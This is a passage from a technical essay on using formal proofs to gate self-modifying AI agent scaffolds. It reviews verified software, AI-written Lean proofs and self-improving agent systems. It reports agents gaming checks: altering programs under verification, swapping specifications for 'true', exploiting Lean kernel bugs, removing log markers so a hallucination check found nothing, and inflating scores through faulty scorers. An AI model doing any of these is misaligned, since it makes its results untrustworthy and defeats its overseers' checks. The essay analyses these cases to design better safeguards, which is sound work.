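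Cedar, Amazon's language for permission rules, combines proofs with tests. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how its developers write each main component twice. They first write a short, readable model in Lean and prove properties of it, for instance that a rule forbidding a request always overrides a rule permitting it. They then write the fast version that customers use in Rust. They have no proof about the Rust code, so they feed millions of random inputs to both versions and investigate whenever the answers differ.

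The model had 1,673 lines, its proofs had 5,714 and the Rust code had 15,693. Checking all the proofs and compiling the model took about three minutes. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) reports that by 2026 the team was running about 100 million comparisons every night.

Random tests exposed 21 bugs, and the proofs exposed four, all in the validator, which checks rules for mistakes before anyone uses them. One of those four made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Random testing missed it because those inputs were so unlikely, but the developers noticed it when they tried to prove that the validator always finishes. Some of the bugs that testing found were in the Lean model, which, for example, rejected a valid form of internet address. A proof that the Rust code matched the model would have required the Rust code to make the same mistake.

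With this arrangement, a developer can make the Rust code faster without changing any proofs, because all the proofs are about the model. But the product can differ from the model in ways the tests don't cover. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that their random tests missed, including an error in how the Rust code determined whether a user belongs to a group. A proof about the Rust code would have caught that error. They considered writing such proofs but decided that the tools for doing so were not yet good enough.

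Amazon made a similar choice for an older authorization engine written in Java. According to *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, the company's engineers found it more effective to write a new engine in Dafny, a language designed for verification, than to prove the old one correct. They translated the Dafny code into readable Java and compared the two engines' behaviour on 10¹⁵ samples from live use.

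### Recent figures on keeping proofs up to date

A gate could use the tool that compares old and new Cedar permissions to confirm that an edit adds no permissions, but the tool itself needs a proof. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes the verified version. Writing the models took 158 hours, and the proofs took 505 hours.

Torlak first tried to directly prove the central theorem, that translating a rule into a formula preserves its meaning. This produced about 8,000 lines of proof that covered only part of the language, broke easily and were hard to maintain. Torlak then split the theorem into two more general properties and proved each of them once for every basic operation. With these, the proof of the central theorem is four lines long, and other parts of the tool can reuse the two properties. Modelling five different analyses and proving them correct took one working day.

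Cedar has since gained three major features, and each one required changes both to the main Lean model with its proofs and to SymCert.

| New feature | Main Cedar model and proofs | SymCert |
|---|---|---|
| Types with a fixed list of members | 3 days | A few minutes |
| Dates and durations | 26 days | 8 days |
| Tags attached to users and resources | 1 day | 4 days |

The first feature took little time to add to SymCert because the tool already handled a special case of it. Dates and durations added 15 new functions, each of which needed its own proofs, and the developer who added them to SymCert was new to Lean. These times come partly from commit records and include writing the new models, so they don't measure proof repair alone.

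They are far below seL4's person-years. Cedar is simpler than an operating-system kernel, which probably explains much of the difference, but Torlak's failed first attempt shows that the structure of a proof matters too. *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* suggests that such work can also become predictable: one full-time engineer and two interns at Amazon specified and verified 171 functions of a shared C library in 24 weeks, one week less than forecast.

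### One proof for every later program

Another way to deal with frequent change is to verify the tool that processes the changes. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program does. CakeML's compiler has a similar proof for a language in the ML family. Its developers also ran the compiler on itself inside the proof assistant, so the theorem covers the compiler's own machine code. Programmers can then edit their programs as often as they like, and only a change to the compiler requires a new proof about compilation.

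*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes testing CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. The researchers compiled each random program with several compilers and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, sometimes produced wrong code without any warning, but CompCert's errors were in parts that the proof didn't cover.

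*A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes Yang and colleagues, who report that an early-2011 version of CompCert was the only compiler they tested in which Csmith found no wrong-code errors, even after about six years of processor time. In the middle stages of CompCert, which optimise the program, they also found none of the errors they had found in all the other compilers.

This is strong evidence that the proof worked where it applied, but ordinary compilers later caught up on this particular test. In two runs of a million random programs each, CompCert produced no detectable errors, and GCC, which is unverified, produced one. By then, Csmith had helped GCC's developers find and fix many bugs. Heavy testing can evidently remove most of the errors that the same kind of test can find, but the proof also covers programs that Csmith would never generate.

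### Errors that the proofs did not prevent

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern in three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay in agreement even when some of them crash or messages go missing, which makes it hard to program correctly. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs and found 16, none of them in the protocols that keep the computers in agreement. Mature systems without proofs have had many bugs in those protocols.

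Eleven of the 16 bugs involved the ordinary code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi, for instance, regularly saved a snapshot of its data, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. In another case, a function that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code crashed when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The function was logically correct, but it ran out of a kind of memory that the proof didn't cover.

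Three more bugs were in the verification tools. Two could make IronFleet's tools approve incorrect programs, one when the installed libraries were incompatible and the other when the operating system interrupted the tools at the wrong moment. A proof gate should therefore reject an edit unless the checker explicitly accepts the proof, including when the checker crashes or returns no result.

The last two bugs were in specifications, and one is especially relevant to self-modifying agents. IronFleet's code ensured that a repeated request, such as a payment sent twice because of a network fault, took effect only once, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by editing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include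 the feature. A self-modifying agent could remove a safeguard in the same way, perhaps to run faster, and the edit would pass a proof gate if the specification didn't require the safeguard.

Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that can expose such gaps by disabling parts of a program one at a time and checking whether verification still succeeds. If it does, either the disabled part was unnecessary or the specification is incomplete. Their full set of testing tools detects 13 of the 16 bugs while testing only the unproved parts and their interfaces with the proved ones.

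A case from 2026 shows that these gaps persist in newer tools. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib with random inputs. The testing found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One let an attacker make the program stop working, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code used by every compiled Lean program, including the agent runtime L3M.

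### What to prove when the code keeps changing

Engineers in these projects mostly wrote proofs for small parts that many other things depend on and whose purpose rarely changes. The official definition of HMAC, for example, had changed only once since 2002, and that change didn't affect what HMAC computes. The code that implements HMAC changes far more often, but each new version has to meet the same specification.

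In an agent's scaffold, the code that counts spending, checks permissions and installs edits could form a small core with a fixed specification. Prompts, search strategies and most tools could stay outside the core, where the agent may change them without a proof, provided that every payment and file access still goes through the core. Device drivers in seL4 similarly run as ordinary programs outside the kernel. A new driver needs no new kernel proof, although the kernel's proof doesn't show that the driver works.

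The resulting costs would differ greatly from one edit to the next.

- **An edit outside the core** needs no new proof, as long as the agent can't bypass the core.
- **A faster version of a function inside the core** should usually pass an automatic check of the kind s2n uses.
- **A new operation inside the core** needs its own proof that it preserves the existing invariants. For seL4's simplest new system call, this took up to a week for a feature that took a day to write.
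- **A new way to create or share permissions** could disturb invariants throughout the core, as seL4's reply capabilities did.

A gate that required a person-week for each new operation would be useless to an agent that proposes edits every hour. But most of that time goes to people writing proofs, and AI agents can now write some proofs. People would still have to decide what belongs in the core, notice what its specification leaves out, and test the connections between the core and everything else, where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs.

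## Can AI agents write the proofs, and can those proofs be trusted?

In 2026, AI agents wrote two of the largest formal proofs in existence, each in less than a month. The 20 person-years that went into seL4's proof are therefore a poor guide to how much work a proof requirement would take now.

### Two very large proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, started a community project to write the proof in Lean, which people expected to take years. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude produced a complete Lean proof in 11 days in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

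People wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and occasionally told the agents what to work on next. The finished proof has 13 million lines. The agents were translating a known argument, with a published account to follow and 106 files from earlier human projects to adapt.

The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that keeps a shared graph of statements. Each agent picks an unproved statement and may use the statements below it in the graph, which other agents prove separately. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma that one reviewing agent approved. A second agent caught the error by computing a case that the first had only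 argued about.

Axiom Math's project was even larger. It formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. These agents also had a plan to follow, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have published this blueprint alongside the proof in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The formal proof had to depart from the published record in 34 noteworthy places.

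The agents wrote less mathematics than the line counts suggest. In Claude's assessment of the Fermat proof, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and about a fifth of the lines are copies. The cost is still low by the standards of verified software. The agents produced about six billion tokens, which would cost $150,000 at an illustrative price of $25 per million, not counting the text they read. Smaller projects need far less. Anthropic's researchers formalized a theorem about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes in three days, using three personal subscriptions.

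Upkeep would matter more to a proof gate because the code its proofs cover keeps changing. When the Fermat proof moved to a newer version of Lean, 26% of its proof files changed and 19% needed individual repair. Rebuilding everything takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. A gate for a small core would have far less to rebuild, but it would need the same kind of repairs.

### Why a fixed statement helps

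Anthropic could hand the agents nearly the whole job because the theorem fits on one line and mathematicians agree on what it means. The agents wrote many definitions, some narrower than the textbook versions. None of these appears in the final statement, which uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a bad definition could have blocked the proof but couldn't have changed what the theorem means.

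The classification is harder to judge. Buzzard explains in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that the classification's Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which AI also wrote. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups among them. He writes that by far the strongest evidence for the statement's correctness is that Axiom's code proves it.

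A checked proof is good evidence against mistakes that make a theorem's formal statement too strong, since these tend to make the proof fail, but it can miss mistakes that make the statement too weak. In the theorem that every finite simple group is on a list, a wrong definition of one exceptional group would leave the real group off the list. The theorem would then be false, and a sound checker would accept no proof of it. Buzzard also gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, and so can't be proved, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. But if a definition is too broad, the list of groups has extra entries, which makes the theorem easier to prove, and the mistake can pass unnoticed.

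This problem can affect every part of a software specification. No agreed library defines "spending" or "permission" for a particular agent's scaffold, so somebody has to write those definitions for the first time. An edit may also change the data structures that the specification mentions, in which case the specification has to change too.

Even in mathematics, it's easy to assume that a proof covers more than it does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. The Xena post counts 290 results that come with code, and in about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, so it would be the reader's mistake to take "comes with Lean code" to mean "a computer has checked the result".

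### How well agents prove programs correct

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measures the ability that AI agents would need to pass a proof gate. Vericoding means writing a program from a formal specification, together with a proof that the program meets it. In one task, the model receives a definition of the number that a list of bits represents. It must write a function that takes two such lists and returns a third, and prove that the number for the third list is the sum of the numbers for the first two. Most tasks ask for a single function, and solutions typically need fewer than 100 lines.

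The benchmark covers the languages Dafny and Lean, as well as Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver does most of the proof work, and the programmer adds hints such as loop invariants. Lean usually requires the programmer to write out more of the proof. For most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the error messages after each failure.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
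|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The models had little trouble writing programs but much more trouble proving them correct. Longer solutions failed more often. Verus was probably harder than Dafny partly because it checks for overflow, when a number is too big for the space the machine gives it. Bursuc and colleagues attribute the low Lean scores mostly to training that concentrated on mathematics rather than programs.

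These figures are best read as a lower limit, since the models are more than a year old and had only a few attempts. Progress on an easier task has been fast. In DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs, the model is given the code and specification and only has to add the hints that let the solver finish. The best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for a single model in 2025. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.0% on HumanEvalDafny, a similar test built from short programming exercises, compared with 86.9% for the best earlier method in its comparison.

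Scores on single functions are a weaker guide to performance on whole projects. If an agent had a 97% chance of proving each function and a project had 30 of them, it would prove all 30 only about 40% of the time, assuming that failures are independent and it doesn't get another try. Newer benchmarks test project-level work directly. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses one that requires completing or repairing proofs inside an existing Lean project, which is close to what a gate would require after each edit. *Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can build entire verified repositories in Lean and gives credit only when every specification has a proof. A proof gate would have to be equally strict, because partial credit would reward agents for the easy specifications and a missing proof may mean that the code is wrong.

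### Proving a different program

An agent that can't prove a program correct may change the program. Suppose a function should add up a list but starts its total at 1 instead of 0. The function doesn't meet its specification, so no proof hints can make verification succeed. If the agent changes the 1 to a 0, the proof succeeds, and the agent appears to have verified the original function.

Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents built on frontier models made subtle changes to the programs they were meant to verify, such as altering a variable's starting value. Checks that compared the programs as text missed these changes, so the agents' reported success rates were too high. The remedy is to compare syntax trees, which represent a program by its structure. A checker removes the added hints from both versions and requires the remaining trees to be identical, so it ignores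 new comments and line breaks but catches a changed starting value.

A gate that installs exactly the version it has checked is less vulnerable to this trick. If the agent is allowed to edit the function, replacing the 1 with a 0 is a good edit. The comparison matters when the agent is supposed to add a proof to code that will stay unchanged, for example in a protected core.

An agent can also change the statement it is asked to prove. Bursuc and colleagues had to guard against models that replaced the required result with "true", which any program satisfies. They locked the specifications and searched each answer for known ways of bypassing the checker. They also prepared for a cheat they never saw, in which a model opens a comment in one part of an answer and closes it in another so that the specification between them disappears. They inspected samples of the successful answers by hand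 and found no cheating that their script had missed.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) faced a harder case in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, because their agents rewrite the code that runs next to the scoring system. A fixed program that the agents cannot change therefore ignores any success they report. It attaches each proof to its own copy of the theorem and checks the proof again. It also rejects proofs that contain top-level commands, which an agent could use to substitute an easier theorem.

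### Extra assumptions

A gate also has to limit what a proof may assume, as ProofPatch's does with its list of permitted axioms. Proof languages provide several ways to assume something without proving it, which is useful while a proof is unfinished. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. Dafny has annotations that make the verifier accept a statement without proof, skip part of a program or trust code from outside Dafny (*Verified but Vacuous*, 2026, citing the Dafny manual).

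Some assumptions are harder to spot. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a tiny Lean file that appears to prove Fermat's theorem. The security company found the trick while using GPT-5.6 to test a method of reviewing code. The trick uses a Lean function that extracts part of a text. If a program asks for one character at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. A proof that used both answers could show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and could then prove anything from that contradiction.

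The proof here used a Lean feature that accepts the result of running compiled code, which adds the compiler to the code that must be trusted. Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, was not at fault. Lean records the use of this feature as an extra axiom, and a one-line command lists the axioms behind any theorem. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three standard axioms, so a gate can automatically reject any proof that uses another. Anthropic's build of the Fermat proof included this check. The team also ran comparator, a tool that confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly the approved statement in a short reference file, using only the permitted axioms, and runs the proof through the kernel again.

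### Faults in the checker

The kernel itself had faults in 2026. Lean's release notes (2026) for 22 July describe one that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. It let a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel get any theorem accepted. Compiling a Lean file can run programs in that file, which is also why Buzzard compiled the Fermat proof in a sandbox. This fault did not affect Comparator.

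A more serious one came to light within days. The Collatz conjecture states that repeatedly halving even numbers and turning every odd number n into 3n + 1 always leads to 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. It exploited an error in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction three days later, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report, according to the account quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

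Comparator offered no protection this time, because it relies on the same kernel. Nanoda, a separately written checker for Lean proofs, did not have the error. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's error and an unrelated nanoda error that had been fixed only shortly before. The Lean project acknowledges this in its notes for 28 July 2026. Lean has since fixed more kernel errors, some of which also get past comparator unless someone runs a second checker such as nanoda.

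Running two independent checkers is still worthwhile, because a false proof must then exploit an error in each. The Fermat proof passed both. But independence gives less protection against an author who is looking for errors than against accidents. AI models helped people find these faults, and a self-modifying agent that gains from having its edits accepted could search in the same way. A gate should therefore run checkers in a separate process that the agent's code can't enter, and recheck old proofs whenever someone fixes a fault. It also needs a way to withdraw an edit whose proof turns out to be invalid.

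### Specifications that are too weak

The most common failure in the vericoding study was a flawed specification, which involved no cheating or faulty checker. Among the successful answers that Bursuc and colleagues inspected, roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that an AI had translated badly from another language. About a quarter of the inspected proofs therefore established something other than what the benchmark's designers intended. When a weak specification allowed a trivial program, the models supplied one that satisfied it. The sample was small, with five answers from each source in each language, and the specifications came from a large collection assembled partly by machine. People writing one specification for an important component would probably do better.

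The spending limit shows how this could happen in a scaffold. The invariant was *spent* ≤ *limit*. Suppose an agent proposes an edit that deletes the line adding each call's cost to *spent*. The counter then stays at zero, so the invariant holds in every state and is easy to prove, but the agent can spend without limit. Asking which bad programs would satisfy the invariant exposes this gap. To close it, the specification must also state that *spent* is at least the total cost of all completed calls, and take that total from a record the agent can't edit.

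Several tests can expose such gaps before a specification goes into use.

- **Try bad programs.** As with the deliberately broken versions of s2n, verification should fail once someone deletes the line that records costs.
- **Look for an example.** If a rule applies only to calls that cost less than nothing, every program obeys it, because there are no such calls. Asking for one realistic input that meets a rule's conditions reveals this.
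- **Keep some tests hidden.** Some of the vericoding tasks come with ordinary tests that the model never sees. A program that satisfies the specification but fails a hidden test points to something the specification left out.
- **Compare with a trusted program.** *SkillForge* (2026), a system that generates verified Dafny programs, has separate scores for programs that pass the verifier and programs that also behave the same as a reference version. The difference between the two scores measures how much the specifications fail to pin down.
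- **Derive a statement that people already trust.** Anthropic's build proves the standard library's own version of Fermat's Last Theorem from the agents' version, so readers don't have to rely on the agents' wording.

The last two need something trustworthy to compare against, which a new scaffold component often lacks. Bursuc and colleagues also asked a language model to compare each translated specification with its original. This caught attempts to make the task trivial, but they found on inspection that some bad translations still got through.

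### The cost that remains

As proofs take less human work, specification makes up a larger share of what remains. Torlak's hours for the verified Cedar tool suggest that if agents had written every proof with no human effort, the models would still have taken roughly a quarter of the original human work. The actual amount could be smaller, because agents can also help write models, or larger, because someone would have to check the models that agents wrote.

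People need to read much less than agents write. For Fermat's Last Theorem, they had to read one line out of 13 million. For the classification, they have to read about 5,600 lines out of 43 million, and as of November 2026 nobody was known to have checked all 5,600. The part of a scaffold's specification that covers spending and permissions might be a few pages long. A person can read that much, but they also have to notice what is missing, and every later edit to the core will rely on their judgement.

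Agents can do part of this work as well. One agent could draft the specification, and another could look for harmful programs that satisfy it, with the proof checker confirming that each one does. The agent whose edits must pass the gate should do neither job, since it benefits from any gap in the specification. When the search finds a program that meets the specification but does something unexpected, a person still has to decide whether that behaviour is acceptable.

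## What happens when agents rewrite their scaffolds and only tests stand in the way?

So far, agents that rewrite their own scaffolds have done so almost entirely without proofs. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) compares more than a dozen such systems, which judge edits by benchmark scores, by replaying records of earlier runs or by having a language model review the edits. The developers of several systems have described their failures in enough detail that we can ask whether a proof would have prevented each one.

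### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped Schmidhuber's proof requirement because they thought that most changes could not, in practice, be proven to help. A new testing tool, for example, may help an agent built on one model but confuse one built on another. Their system, the DGM, instead produces many versions of a coding agent and tests them.

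It began with a single agent, a language model with two tools. One ran shell commands, and the other could view a file or overwrite it completely. Each round then went as follows.

1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. **Find a weakness.** A separate model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement. Its instructions rule out fixes that would help with only one particular task.
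3. **Edit.** The parent makes the proposed change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. **Test.** On SWE-bench Verified, the child attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. If it solves over 40% of these and ranks among the two best agents so far, it attempts another 140.
5. **Archive.** Every child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

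The rule for choosing parents gives each agent a weight. For an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children, the weight is

**1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).**

An agent with no children gets a weight of 0.5 if it solves half its tasks and 0.047 if it solves a fifth. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, so the weaker agent, still with no children, is almost as likely to be the next parent.

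The agents could change their prompts, tools and procedures, but not the underlying model, the benchmark, the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These results are from 2025 and used models that are now far out of date, so they show how much self-editing added rather than what agents can do today. Zhang and colleagues also switched off parts of the system to see which mattered. The Polyglot scores in these tests come from a subset of 50 tasks, on which the first agent scored 14.0%.

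| Version of the system | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the agent with the best score | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; always edits the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive matters because edits often go wrong. Only 51% of the agents that the full DGM produced on SWE-bench could still edit code. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. A gate that required every edit to raise the score would have ended that lineage at the first of these two.

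A proof gate could avoid this problem by requiring a proof only when someone wants to put an agent from the archive into real use. The agents in the archive are only candidates, and they run in sandboxes with time limits, so the search could pass through versions that have no proof. Until an agent reached the gate, safety would depend on the sandbox.

One of the most productive edits gave the agent a tool that replaces a piece of text in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. A proof could establish that the tool replaces the old text and changes nothing else if that text appears exactly once, and otherwise leaves the file alone. The agent wrote tests for just these cases. Only running the benchmark could show whether the tool makes the agent better at programming.

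The measured benefit of scaffold edits also depends on the model. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer Claude model into the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench, it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the initial agent with the same model. But the agent that had evolved on Polyglot with an OpenAI model gained only a little over one percentage point with either of two Claude models. Developers who change the model should therefore retest earlier scaffold edits.

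### An agent that disabled a check on itself

Zhang and colleagues also used the DGM to try to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

The researchers had the scaffold put special markers in its log at every real tool call so they could detect made-up ones. A model that imitated the log would copy the markers too, so a marker in the model's own text revealed a made-up call. An agent earned up to one point for avoiding made-up calls. If it avoided them, it could earn up to one more for using real tools throughout.

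One agent scored 1.67 out of 2.0 by reducing the model's made-up tool results. Its ancestors had tried several remedies, such as deleting results from the model's text when no tool had produced them. Another agent reached the perfect score after only two edits. The second edit removed from the log the markers that the check looked for, although the instructions said not to change them. The model kept making up results, but it no longer had markers to copy, so the check found none.

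The agents could not see the checking code while they edited themselves. They cheated in this way more often when the researchers left the code visible, so hiding it reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it.

A proof gate would have rejected the edit if the specification had required every real tool call to write its markers. This is an ordinary invariant about the scaffold's code, and the edited code breaks it at the first call. Keeping the logging code in a file that the agent can't change would also have prevented the edit, without any proof.

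Neither protection covers every way of defeating the check. An agent could leave the logging code alone and add a line to its prompt telling the model never to write a marker. The invariant would still hold and the check would find nothing, but the model could keep inventing results. No proof about the scaffold can rule this out, because the model writes the invented text.

A more useful specification would limit what invented text can affect. For instance, it could let the scaffold mark a job as tested only if the program that runs the tests has recorded a pass. The gate can prove from the scaffold's code alone that this rule holds, whatever the model writes.

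### What other systems made editable

The idea of a program that edits its own problem-solving methods is much older than language models. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that created, changed and tested its own rules of thumb. It relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules. More recent systems replaced the user's judgement with automatic scores and made more of the agent editable.

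STOP, a forerunner of the DGM, used a program to improve other programs and made that program editable too. It evaluated each new version by the quality of the solutions that version produced. Gödel Agent replaced the separate improver with a single agent that both solves tasks and rewrites itself, and it evaluated the edits by the agent's results on those tasks.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine lets agents edit the same things as the DGM but changes how it chooses which agent to develop. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, explain that an agent's own success rate is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. The machine therefore scores each agent on the combined results of that agent and all its descendants. If an agent solves 30 of 100 tasks and its descendants solve 270 of 500, its score is 300 out of 600, or 50%.

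Scoring a rewrite partly by the value of later rewrites resembles Schmidhuber's target theorem, which also counts that value. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a theorem showing that, under certain assumptions, access to the true score would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real system has only an estimate of the score from the tests it has run so far.

*Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes an agent that starts with only shell commands and extends its scaffold while working on a task. The benchmark grades the finished task, so the agent's edits are not tested before it first uses them. A proof gate for such an agent would have to run during the task, which is realistic only for properties that a solver can check in seconds.

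In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the improvement procedure editable as well. The DGM had a fixed step that found a weakness and wrote the instruction for the next edit, but a hyperagent can rewrite that step. The model, the evaluation method and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents stayed fixed. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) notes that the initial checks require only valid Python and a completed evaluation, so a new version doesn't have to match its parent's score.

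The improvement procedures that hyperagents developed were useful beyond their original tasks. Zhang and colleagues took procedures that had evolved for reviewing papers and designing robot rewards, and used them to build graders for mathematical proofs. After 50 rounds, the graders reached a median score of 0.63, while the original procedure was still at zero. Part of this gain came from learning to give answers in the required format, which the first grader had failed to do.

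When an agent edits its own improvement procedure, its scaffold becomes harder to judge by test scores, because a bad procedure may cause harm several versions later. This is less of a problem for a proof gate outside the agent, which checks each edit in the same way, however the agent came up with it.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine also lets agents develop the evaluators. This is useful for tasks such as writing papers, where no benchmark can grade the result. Iacob and colleagues divide the search into periods and keep the evaluator fixed within each one. At the end of a period, a new evaluator replaces the old one only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that people have accepted or rejected. After a replacement, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator. On a coding benchmark, an agent developed with an evolving code reviewer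 solved 82.1% of tasks kept out of the search, compared with 75.0% for one developed with a fixed evaluator.

The program that compares the evaluators stays fixed, and so do the examples. If each measured score is within η of the true one, a replacement can be at most 2η worse than the evaluator it replaces. This guarantee covers only accuracy on the examples, so an evaluator can do well on them and still be easy to fool with the kind of work that agents learn to produce. Iacob and colleagues found some reviewers too lenient towards machine-written papers and corrected this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting papers that the previous reviewer had accepted.

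A fixed evaluator also does not protect against bad tasks. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found that contaminated benchmarks can pass flaws to later versions of an agent, and that the flaws often persist after further evolution on clean benchmarks. These flaws appear in the programs the agent writes for other people, so a proof that the agent's own scaffold stays within its permissions would not detect them. The gate would also need a specification for the agent's output, and would have to check each program the agent delivers against it.

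### Locked grading in the Infinity Machine

Ganesan's Infinity Machine, the self-editing research agent, keeps its scorers, hidden test data, budget and gate in a protected part of the program. Agents run in sandboxes that don't contain these files, and the gate rejects an edit if any byte of a protected file has changed. The protected part also records tool calls instead of relying on the agent's report, so the edit that removed the DGM's markers would not have worked here.

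When a task has hidden data, agents see only a public score, and a private score on the hidden data determines the result. Each proposed edit comes with a list of the problems it should fix, and the system compares this list with the actual outcome. The system keeps every version so the operator can restore an earlier one.

These protections have barely been tested against self-edits. Only one edit reached the gate, the playbook that failed the cost check. It raised the score from 0.927 to 0.944 on one set of tasks, a gain small enough to be chance, and left it at 1.000 on the other. It also doubled the running cost. All the discoveries Ganesan reports therefore came from the original scaffold.

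In the experiments, agents exploited faulty scorers four times while solving research problems, not editing themselves. One task was to design the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. In two and a half minutes, one agent got its parameter count down to one by writing four of the network's weights into the program as constants, which the counter ignored. Under stricter counting, the network had five parameters.

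In another task, agents searched telescope data for planets passing in front of stars. One agent noted that the scorer put no limit on credit for events seen only once or twice, and submitted 279 of them.

Two evaluators could be exploited for a full round of search before Ganesan fixed them. Of 104 recorded runs across 14 problems, 39 beat their starting solution, but a faulty scorer accounted for some or all of the gain in eight of those.

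Locked grading can't prevent this, because the agents found solutions that the scorers rated too highly, without altering the scorers. Hidden data also doesn't help when a single program can check an answer exactly, because the private score comes from running the same program again, with the same faults. The human review of self-edits that gain more than 0.3 adds some protection, but an exploit worth 0.1 would not trigger it.

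A proof gate would not have caught the hidden constants, because the parameter counter did return 1 for the agent's program and the agent could have proved it. The fault was in the definition of "parameter", and somebody had to notice that constants can serve the same purpose as weights. Writing the scorer in a formal language would at least have forced its author to define "parameter" exactly, but the first definition might still have been wrong.

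A proof could easily have ruled out another error. In one run, an agent wrote the scorer for a task about sorting networks, which sort a list through a fixed sequence of comparisons. The aim was to use fewer comparisons than the record of 180. The agent entered the two ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0 and the record scored 0.455, while a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The automatic validation and a second agent that audited the scorer both missed the mistake.

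The missing requirement is that, of two valid networks, the one with fewer comparisons never gets the lower score. The scoring formula is linear, so proving this would take one step. A test that compared the scores of two networks would have worked just as well, but nobody had included one.

### Updates that are safe only on their own

The failures so far came from a single edit or a single scorer. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (September 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues looked for harm that appears only after an agent has accepted several updates, each safe alone.

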